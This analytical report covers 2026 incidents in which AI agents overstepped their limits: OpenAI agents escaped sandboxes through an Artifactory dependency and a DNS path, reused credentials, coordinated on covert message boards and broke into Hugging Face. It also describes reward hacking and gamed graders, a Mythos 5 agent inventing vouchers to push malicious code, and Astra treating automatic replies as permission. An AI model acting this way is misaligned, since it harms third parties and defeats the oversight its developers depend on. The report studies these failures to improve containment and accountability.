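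In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and put pressure on the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that a Mythos 5 agent had left in public and put attack code on a server reachable from the internet, but the code did not work.

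These runs cannot show the effect of turning classifiers off, because AISI had them off in every run and other conditions had also changed. AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran, and found the problem through general security monitoring after unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed which networks the agents could attack and named some systems they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules.

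The runs show that switching classifiers off is not enough to cause this behavior, since it was absent from 112 runs. The model also matters a great deal. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted several models from a particular point in the Mythos 5 record. Mythos 5 went on to attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies to a run that had already reached that point. Over whole runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind about a fifth of the time.

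The classifiers may well have prevented the attack on the software project, since AISI describes them as filters that block dangerous behavior. But they would probably have blocked much of the assigned challenge too. Comparing runs with the classifiers on and off would then mainly show that the test ended early with them on, and would provide little evidence about whether the agent respects limits while it works.

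AISI could switch the classifiers off only because the developers allowed it to. OpenAI responded to the incident by promising to review how it assesses outside testers' requests to lower safeguards. A developer can be held accountable for its decisions on these requests even when someone else runs the test.

In September AISI published a pre-release test of Astra. This test took place entirely in simulation, again with classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, so the figure is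 for an agent that had evidence that the ordinary routes were closed.

AISI then tightened the instructions to allow attacks only on a list of local targets, Help Net Security reports. Even with this clear instruction, Astra still occasionally completed supply-chain attacks. It had often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An approval step that no person monitors could therefore make matters worse, because the agent may treat an automatic reply as permission.

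These percentages compare models and, again, do not measure the effect of the classifiers. They also conflict with OpenAI's own simulation. Astra was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test, but in OpenAI's simulation Astra never attacked the surrounding systems and GPT-5.6 Sol often did. The two organisations set different tasks and counted different acts, so both results may be correct. In other AISI tests, reported by Axios in July, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time. A model has no single rate of misbehavior that a developer can look up before choosing its safeguards, so OpenAI's figure of less than 1% may not hold in other tests.

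A model may also behave differently when it suspects that it is in a simulation. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in the follow-up work because of improved training or because they noticed that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

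After the July incident, AISI started building monitoring that can flag or block an action while a test is running. It also began requiring a reason for internet access, which it had previously granted by default in this kind of test. It still ran its Zero Energy test in December with the models' safeguards, including classifiers, disabled.

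## Containment: what the system can reach

OpenAI was relying on containment in July, when most other safeguards were off. Trained refusals and system prompts affect what a model tries to do, but containment has to limit what the model can reach whatever it tries.

### The parts of containment

An agent's commands run on a computer, so the developer has to separate them from the rest of that machine. The developer can use a container, which is walled off but shares the machine's operating system, or a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and has its own operating system. A virtual machine is usually harder to break out of, but not a complete barrier. According to OpenAI, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their test sandboxes on 9 July.

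That did not give them internet access, because network limits still restricted which addresses a sandbox could contact. When one of the two agents tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt.

Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that prove who is asking for access. An agent with a valid key doesn't need to find a security flaw, because the system it contacts treats it as an authorised user. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's cloud used stolen credentials to read 956 entries in the company's credential store. The usual precaution is to give each run only the access it needs. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post on the intrusion, adds that the access should expire quickly.

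Most research environments also have shared services, which are programs that many runs use, such as a store of software packages. Runs that are otherwise separate can interact through these services.

Detection covers attempts to leave as well as successful ones, so that someone can stop the run before an agent gets out.

### What "no direct internet access" leaves open

Suppose an agent needs a software package from a public website that its sandbox cannot contact. The agent requests the package from an internal store, which downloads it and passes it on. If the agent can also make the store fetch something else or send a message out, it has indirect internet access. Blocking the sandbox's own connections will not prevent this, because the store makes the outside connection.

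OpenAI's research environment had a store of this kind. Before July, each run had its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI set network limits separately and varied them by task. Some runs were meant to have no internet or tools, and others had limited browsing or package access. Packages came through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Web pages came through another intermediary, WebCache, which applied central rules. Until early July, many runs used the same credential for Artifactory.

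OpenAI says it weighed security against usefulness, given what it then knew about the threat. The compromise was sensible for most tasks. An agent that cannot install packages cannot do much ordinary programming, and Artifactory made installation more reliable while reducing the number of direct connections to the outside.

In July, agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls this a design failure in which "an allowed dependency became an Internet path."

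### Layers that fail together

Developers often put several barriers around a system so that one failure does not let it out. How much this helps depends on whether the barriers can fail for the same reason.

A developer puts three barriers around each run, and each barrier fails in 1 run in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. In 100,000 runs, the developer should expect 0.1 escapes, so there will probably be none.

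Now suppose all three barriers depend on one service, which fails in 1 run in 1,000 and disables them all. The developer should expect about 100 escapes in 100,000 runs. That is a thousand times as many as if the barriers failed independently, even though the service is ten times as reliable as any of them. A fourth barrier that depended on the same service would hardly change the total, but halving the service's failure rate would prevent about 50 escapes.

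OpenAI's environment was closer to the second case. Agents used Artifactory to install packages, leave messages for one another, and reach the internet. The messages made the risk greater than calculated in the example, which treats each run as a separate trial. Once one agent had found a way out, others could read about it and repeat it.

### Should OpenAI have allowed for unknown flaws?

OpenAI defends its design by claiming that the flaws were unknown and that the controls suited the threat as the company then understood it.

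The evidence for the first claim is good. JFrog has also described the weakness as previously unknown, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 19 July, the agents did take over one of OpenAI's machines through a Linux flaw that was already public, but OpenAI says this was not part of the route to Hugging Face. So the company could not have patched the flaws that mattered most, because no patch existed.

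The second claim is weaker. OpenAI says its controls addressed the risks of unauthorised network traffic, forbidden destinations and poor records of what a model did on the network. Those risks describe a model that strays outside its permitted access more than one that attacks the services around it. But ExploitGym existed to detect skill at attacking software, so the environment had to contain a model that turned out to have that skill. OpenAI's staff also knew by early July that agents had already taken control of Artifactory once.

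OpenAI has two fair defences. One is that solving practice exercises is different from breaking a commercial product in use, and OpenAI calls the July intrusion the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. This makes the failure more understandable, but a developer that does not know how far an ability extends has reason to be cautious. The other is that a duty to allow for unknown flaws has no obvious limit, because any component might have one, and a developer that assumed every component was already broken could not run a test.

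A narrower standard avoids that problem. The developer assumes that any one component may have undiscovered flaws, and asks whether those flaws alone would let the system escape. The developer does not have to predict what the flaws are. If OpenAI had asked this about Artifactory, the answer would have been yes, because the agents could reach Artifactory and Artifactory could reach the internet.

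Published guidance supports something like this standard. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes current best practice as assuming that a model will misbehave and trying to limit the damage it can do. Rescorla applies this even when nobody is attacking the model, because its behavior is unpredictable. But his draft is dated 26 July, five days after OpenAI's first public statement, so it is imperfect evidence of what a developer should have known beforehand. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also tells organisations to keep ordinary security controls around AI tools that search for vulnerabilities, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

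OpenAI's own report provides better evidence about the earlier standard. It says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that the fundamentals are as vital as ever. These include strong authentication, separation of systems, and least privilege, which means giving each user only the access it needs. Security engineers had followed these principles for decades before July. Sharing one credential across many unrelated runs is hard to reconcile with them.

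OpenAI therefore has a good answer to the charge that it should have known about these particular flaws, but a much poorer one to the charge that flaws in one supporting service should not have been enough to break containment. The company already varied the rules by task, so it could have kept its compromise for ordinary programming tasks and isolated the cyber tests more strictly. For example, installing the necessary packages before each test might have removed the need for a live connection to Artifactory.

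### The changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI stopped using Artifactory in this environment after the intrusion. In August, it announced a new design that accounts for the possibility that an agent has already broken into part of it.

| Part | Before July | Announced in August |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | A container for each run | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network limits | Rules that varied by task | Two separate layers, one at the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines |
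| Shared services | Packages through Artifactory, web pages through WebCache | Remaining services isolated, restricted or replaced |
| Detection | Security alerts, with no monitoring of reasoning on ExploitGym | More sensors, tripwires, monitoring of reasoning, and tools to stop runs quickly |

High-risk runs are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another system, though some may use stored copies of web pages. OpenAI also said it was adding controls to stop a run from changing its own network limits.

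The company promised to keep testing all of this, using its own models to look for weaknesses. Continued testing matters because an environment that is secure when engineers build it may not stay secure. OpenAI notes that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can open a gap that none would have opened alone.

### The escape of 20 September

A month after OpenAI announced its first security changes, an agent escaped containment again, during a training run that was supposed to have access only to an offline copy of the web. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account at length.

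The agent's task was to use a set of clues to find information about a person who had written a blog post. The search tool returned unrelated results. The agent guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information, and searched a copy of that test for the answer. When this failed too, it began testing its network access. It tried to contact a public chatbot, but a filter blocked the request.

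The agent then found that it could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The environment's DNS service could reach the public internet, and the agent used it to pass questions to the chatbot. After the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four, it asked for ways to search the web, fetch websites or open a wider connection.

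In September, as in July, OpenAI had blocked the direct route but left an indirect one through a supporting service. But the cause in September was a gap in OpenAI's own filtering rather than an unknown flaw in another company's product. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It is therefore much harder to argue that nobody could have known about the September flaw.

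After the escape, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, and says that either one alone would have prevented it. OpenAI had already announced two network layers in August. Either those layers were not yet in place for this run, or both let the DNS traffic through. If both let it through, they had the same weakness, which is the problem in the invented example.

Detection was faster in September than in July. Agents had first reached the internet after the rebuild of Artifactory on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes.

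The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer's acknowledgement, although OpenAI's August rules allowed only 30 minutes for checking a severe alert.

OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which is fair, since the agent had sent about 20 questions to a chatbot. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security changes made after July were insufficient. That is hard to dispute for the network limits and the automatic shutdown. OpenAI paused training and other tool use for its most capable models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply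 a "Band-Aid" and restart.

### What further testing found

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its defences. It restarted training on 1 October and published the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They also found ways to communicate between runs that were supposed to be separate.

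One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February. At that point nobody knew it was a security problem, and no new version had come out. A company that installed every published update would still have had the flaw, which is a good reason to design for flaws that nobody has reported.

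OpenAI fixed the flaws its agents had found. According to The Tribune, the company said it had found no way onto the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are hard to use or that the monitors would notice, so the safety of the environment still depends partly on the monitors.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, whose researchers had examined the July agents, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In November, OpenAI announced another round of testing with Cathedral, an outside security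 firm. This should help find more weaknesses, though Cathedral is working as OpenAI's partner and not as an independent auditor.

### What tighter containment costs

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after the intrusion, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case to decide what could safely resume. Some projects needed changes before they could restart.

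OpenAI also lost training time. It spent the two-week summer pause strengthening and testing its research environments, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The September pause took another 11 days, and the company abandoned the model that had escaped.

These costs are evidence that OpenAI gained something from its earlier compromise, but they are a poor measure of what preventing the July intrusion would have cost. They include hurried changes to the whole research environment, and stricter isolation for the cyber tests alone would probably have cost much less.

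Tighter limits can also lead to more attempts to get around them. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when internet access or an expected tool was missing or broken. The September agent tested the network after its search tool had failed. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another internal model that tried to reach the internet after its approved connection stopped working. A developer that removes internet access but keeps tasks that need it gives its agents a reason to try to get around the restriction.

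## Goal specification: what the system is told and trained to pursue

An agent that loses its internet connection will try to work around the loss only if it has a reason to keep going. The developer supplies that reason through the goals it sets, which have three parts. The task is what the developer tells the system to do in a particular run. The reward is the score the developer uses in training to make some behaviors more common and others rarer. The rules on permitted means limit how the system may do the task, for example by naming the computers it may attack.

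An AI system's instructions can contain rules that its scoring does not enforce. Each task in ExploitGym requires an agent to attack a program through a known flaw. If the attack works, the agent can retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that serves as proof of success. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, uses real flaws from ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. According to Wijk and colleagues, the July instructions required agents to use only the named flaw and included a warning that any other approach would fail. But OpenAI's automatic scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag.

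OpenAI was measuring the models in July, not training them, so their ExploitGym scores did not change their later behavior. The rewards that influenced their behavior were those they had received in earlier training.

### Three meanings of "outside the intended scope"

OpenAI says the models acted "beyond the original scope that was intended". That could mean any of three things:

- The system pursues a different end. A company asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent uses the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
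- The system pursues the assigned end by a forbidden means. The agent makes the program pass its tests by rewriting the tests, which the company had told it not to do.
- The system keeps to the assigned end and the permitted means, but causes a kind of harm that nobody considered. The agent repairs the program, and the new version overloads a service that another company relies on.

What the developer has to explain depends on how the harm arose. If the agent pursued a different end than the one specified, the fault is more likely to lie in training, and clearer instructions would probably not have helped. If the agent used a forbidden means, the developer had foreseen the danger and has to explain why it relied on a rule that failed to prevent it. If nobody had considered the harm, the developer has to show that a careful company would have missed it too.

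The Hugging Face intrusion is mainly a case of agents pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means. The agents broke the rules to get a passing score on the tasks OpenAI had set, and they recognised that they were doing so. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of up to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the hacking was an intended part of the task.

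Some of the agents' behavior looks more like the pursuit of a different goal. Agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own scores but might teach the others how to cheat. The group was still trying to get passing scores, but an agent that gave up its own chance was no longer doing the task OpenAI had given it. OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from earlier training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool.

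The intrusion is harder to describe as a harm that nobody had considered, because breaking into another company's servers is an old kind of harm, even though an attack by a group of agents was new.

### How a rewarded shortcut becomes a habit

Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI gives a harmless example from the training of the models involved in the intrusion.

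An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original code. It could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The honest method was to try many inputs and work out what the code had to do. Instead, the agent found a flaw that let it write files to the place where OpenAI kept the hidden copy, and used it to get the original code. It submitted an exact copy and received a positive reward, so training made the model more likely to do the same kind of thing again.

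A hypothetical example shows how training can make a shortcut more common. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times. In 96 attempts it uses the intended method, which succeeds one time in eight, giving 12 successes. In the other 4 it takes a shortcut that the grader always rewards. The shortcut makes up 4% of all attempts but 25% of the rewarded ones (4 of 16). If the model's next 100 attempts matched that rewarded mix, 25 would use the shortcut. After one more round, about 73 would. Real training changes the model more gradually, but it still increases use of the shortcut for as long as the grader cannot distinguish the two methods.

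The effect is worse if the task is broken and honest work never succeeds, because every rewarded attempt is then a shortcut. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a specified update time, although the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time, which also earned a reward. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that the scale of its training and unreliable infrastructure make it hard to ensure that every task has an honest solution.

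After the intrusion, OpenAI searched the models' past reasoning for similar behavior. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, mostly in the form of looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task increased during one run that contributed to the prototype. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, became much more frequent. OpenAI had also trained the prototype while agents had an earlier message board and unintended internet access.

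These are trends in old records, and a model that becomes more capable during training might find more loopholes regardless of its rewards. An experiment Anthropic ran in August, described in Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), provides better evidence that rewards can cause the change. Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks with known loopholes, and the model learned to use them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it then escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials. Anthropic designed the experiment to study this behavior, so it shows that a habit of cheating can spread to other situations, but not how often ordinary training produces such a habit.

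### Unsolvable tasks and long runs

OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Many of ExploitGym's tasks seem impossible, not just extremely hard, because the named flaw doesn't give an attacker enough control to reach the flag. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 40%, which would be at least 269 tasks. If that is right, models have produced correct flags for about 70 tasks that they could not have solved as instructed. Since the scorer did not check how agents got their flags, some of OpenAI's successful results may have been undetected cheating.

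Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. It gave some of them far more reasoning than its products offer, to measure the most they could do. The increase is probably partly because an agent that works for days has more chances to come across a message board. But an agent stops once it solves its task, so one with an impossible task and plenty of time keeps looking. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes persistence as a central precursor of reward hacking, because an agent that has exhausted the legitimate methods may start searching for loopholes. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be highly persistent, which is useful when a hard task has an answer.

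### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

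About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to a summary by Wijk and colleagues, the agents had found a way within four hours to cheat on any task by calculating its flag. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that another model would read their transcripts and disqualify them, a check that OpenAI had never put in place. They spent the following days trying to make a false success look genuine, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

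OpenAI has described the motive differently. In its July account, relayed in Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026), an agent had become "hyperfocused" on its score and gone looking for the answers. The August technical report also says the agents were trying to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels in detail and think the two motives often overlapped.

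In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a passing score, but the difference between the accounts matters for prevention. A developer that thinks its agents are seeking the answers will hide the answers better, which would have done little to stop agents that could already calculate their flags.

Many agents recognised that the attack was wrong or out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that attacking outside infrastructure was not part of the task, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another decided not to take part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, according to a search of the transcripts, but none did.

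OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, including one that OpenAI asked to add about whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behavior. The investigators concluded that it had, because impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. Nobody asked them to assess how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR had recently called for investigations into how agents' motives arise from training and deployment. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the prototype, to protect its intellectual property.

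As a result, the public account of what training rewarded comes from OpenAI alone. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) criticizes a "distinct lack of self-reflection" in OpenAI's report, including about its approach to preventing misalignment. The criticism seems too harsh about the training examples, which are specific and embarrassing, but is fairer about the decisions behind them, because OpenAI explains what the models learned in much more detail than why nobody noticed.

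### "We did not tell it to do that"

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions ruled out the approach they took. OpenAI may still have been careless in choosing the tasks, the training rewards and the time allowed. Similarly, the law can hold employers liable when staff do their assigned work in a forbidden way.

The "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that OpenAI blames in its technical report was less of a coincidence than the company suggests, because OpenAI had brought much of it about. It combined impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. OpenAI chose a test in which more than a fifth of the tasks had no known solution, trained the prototype to keep going, and let some agents reason for much longer than a customer's agent could. It had not planned the message board, but agents had built one before.

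The scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026) reports an analysis of it by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent that could not solve its task would get the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behavior.

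If a pass earns 1 point, a fail earns 0, and cheating works 10% of the time, then an agent given an impossible task earns 0 by being honest and an average of 0.1 by cheating. Honesty would be the better choice if the penalty for getting caught were more than one-ninth of a point, or if an honest report that the task was impossible earned more than a tenth of a point.

This argument applies more strongly to training than to the July test, where the scorer could not catch cheating and the scores did not change the models. Both remedies are also hard to apply in training. In a 2025 OpenAI study, covered in Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*, researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. If a developer instead rewards honest reports of failure, a model may learn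 to call difficult tasks impossible, unless the developer knows which tasks really are impossible.

The best point in OpenAI's favour is that nobody knows how to specify a goal completely. Developers can only reward what they can measure, and a model may be able to score well without doing the work. Each time developers close a loophole, a more capable model may find another. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, which is believable but doesn't cover the ones it hasn't observed.

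Users also often want agents to find shortcuts, such as existing code that does the job, and training that discouraged every unexpected method would make agents less useful. OpenAI says this makes it difficult to draw the boundary between useful shortcuts and cheating. Other researchers have had the same trouble. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of eight coding models, flagged one pattern in every model on a particular task, then concluded it was probably ordinary engineering. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, lets agents reuse public code but counts tampering with the grading or recovering hidden answers as cheating. Its reviewers still had to set aside eleven borderline cases.

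These difficulties would excuse a developer whose agent copied code it should have written itself, but they are a much weaker excuse for the July intrusion. Even if the exact boundary of acceptable behavior is hard to draw, breaking into another company for a better score is clearly outside it, because no user wants an agent to do that.

### Which faults could a developer find beforehand?

A developer can look for unsolvable tasks before it runs a test. Proving that a particular flaw can never lead to a successful attack is difficult, but a developer can easily list the tasks that no model has solved after many attempts. Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check during training. When a whole group of attempts failed, AI judges assessed whether the task was truly hard, badly described, broken or wrongly graded. The report dates from November, so it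 is weak evidence of what was normal in July, but the method needs only records that a developer already keeps.

OpenAI could have run the 198 tasks separately, with less time and stricter isolation, or told agents that they could report a task as impossible. It would not have had to delete the tasks, and a capability test needs some that only a better model could solve.

Cheating on impossible tasks was also foreseeable. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, consists of programming tasks that nobody can pass legitimately. *Truthgate* (2026) recounts that leading models often passed them by means such as changing the tests. OpenAI had its own example from 8 May, when an agent in training needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access, so it tried to attack Artifactory to reach them. OpenAI says it did not intend the task to be impossible.

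A developer can also find unclear limits by reading its own instructions. *Tmax* (2026) describes a small model that was supposed to break a cipher but imported the secret key instead. The model called this cheating in its reasoning, then went ahead because the task "doesn't prohibit" it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, placed a file containing the answer in each task of its CheatBench test and did not forbid models to use it. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, even the best performer, Astra, cheated in 48.2% of trials. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated only 0.8% of the time in a test by the security company Gray Swan, reported in Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. The two tests used different models and situations, so the gap can't be attributed to the rules alone. But a model that uses a file nobody has forbidden may be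 doing what some users would want.

Clear rules do not solve the whole problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating rates between 20.8% and 76.1% across seven agents. Prompts that stressed valid work did not reliably lower these rates. The July agents knowingly broke a clear rule about the named flaw. OpenAI's later experiment with its product prompts and harness had a much better result, but it measured attacks on infrastructure, not cheating in general.

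A developer using the methods of 2026 could not have listed every loophole in its training tasks. Companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set them up and monitor them, according to Financiarul. A developer also could not have reliably predicted when a particular model would start to cheat. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal signal that rises as a model's failures accumulate, before the model cheats. In one of the three models studied, however, researchers could not use the signal to tell runs that ended in cheating from runs that ended in honest failure. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) argues that the field still has no theory of when and why reward hacking happens.

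So OpenAI could have expected some of its agents to cheat on ExploitGym and known which tasks made this most likely, but it could not have predicted how they would do it. In August it promised to make wider use in training of rewards that discourage misaligned behavior, and to set thresholds at which it would intervene in a training run. It also said that many of its methods for meeting these higher standards were in development well before the intrusion. If any were ready by then, OpenAI still has to explain why it had not applied them to a research prototype that it was training to persist.

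## Acting on warnings: whether to stop, continue or disclose

Between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI staff noticed three times that agents had got around their limits. Work continued after the first two. After the third, OpenAI repaired the damage and restarted its cyber tests within two days. Agents first broke into Hugging Face four days later.

### What staff saw and what they decided

The dates in this table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

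| Date | What staff learned | Who learned it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and some agents had forbidden internet access | An internal team | No action reported |
| 27 June | Agents on ExploitGym were scanning the research network, and were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems | Staff responding to a security alert | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
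| 5 July | Agents had administrator-level control of Artifactory | Incident responders | Took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Nothing new reported | | Restarted the cyber tests |
| 16–17 July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Staff who learned of its announcement | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Artifactory accounts were behaving oddly, and the cause was an ExploitGym run | Staff responding to a security alert | Began stopping ExploitGym |
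| 20–21 July | OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the intrusion | The same investigation | Told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |
| 23–29 July | A copy of the research prototype was still running after the main shutdown | Staff closing down the model | Shut down the known runs by the 23rd, ended all training and use on the 25th, and stopped the last copy on the 29th |

The responders on 27 June did not know that agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory the day before. OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July. By then the agents had spent more than a week installing their own scripts on the service and running commands through them. The agents were discovered because their heavy use of Artifactory made it stop working.

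Some commentators treat two separate message boards as one. Agents started the first on 12 May by leaving notes in files, using a credential OpenAI had given them for installing software. It disappeared when OpenAI took Artifactory offline. They started the second on 8 July, on the rebuilt service, by writing messages into folder names. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 days from the first sighting to the last shutdown, which is correct if the internal team made its observation on 26 May itself. But it also lists the July board's 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June. Responders in June could not have seen activity on that scale, so merging the boards makes their decision look worse than it was.

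### When does a company know something?

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. One team knew, and whether that counts as the company knowing depends on what the team could do about it and whether it had a clear way to tell others. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told.

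Knowledge can also be scattered among several groups, each holding a piece that means little by itself. By 5 July, one group at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, another had seen agents in a hacking test trade messages and move through the network, and a third had found that agents controlled Artifactory. Together, these facts showed that agents in separate runs were helping one another get out, which is more alarming than any one of the facts alone.

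Adding up the pieces in this way can be unfair, because it credits a company with a conclusion that no one in it had reached. A large company holds millions of facts, and an investigator who already knows which ones matter can pick them out. The objection is weaker in this case because all three groups were looking at misuse of the same service within six weeks. Anyone who asked on 5 July whether agents had misused Artifactory before should have been able to find out, if the earlier groups had kept records.

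In a decision to stop, the knowledge of the people with the power to make it matters most. OpenAI makes two claims about what its leaders knew on 5 July, and they need different defences. It says that neither the existence of the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" that day.

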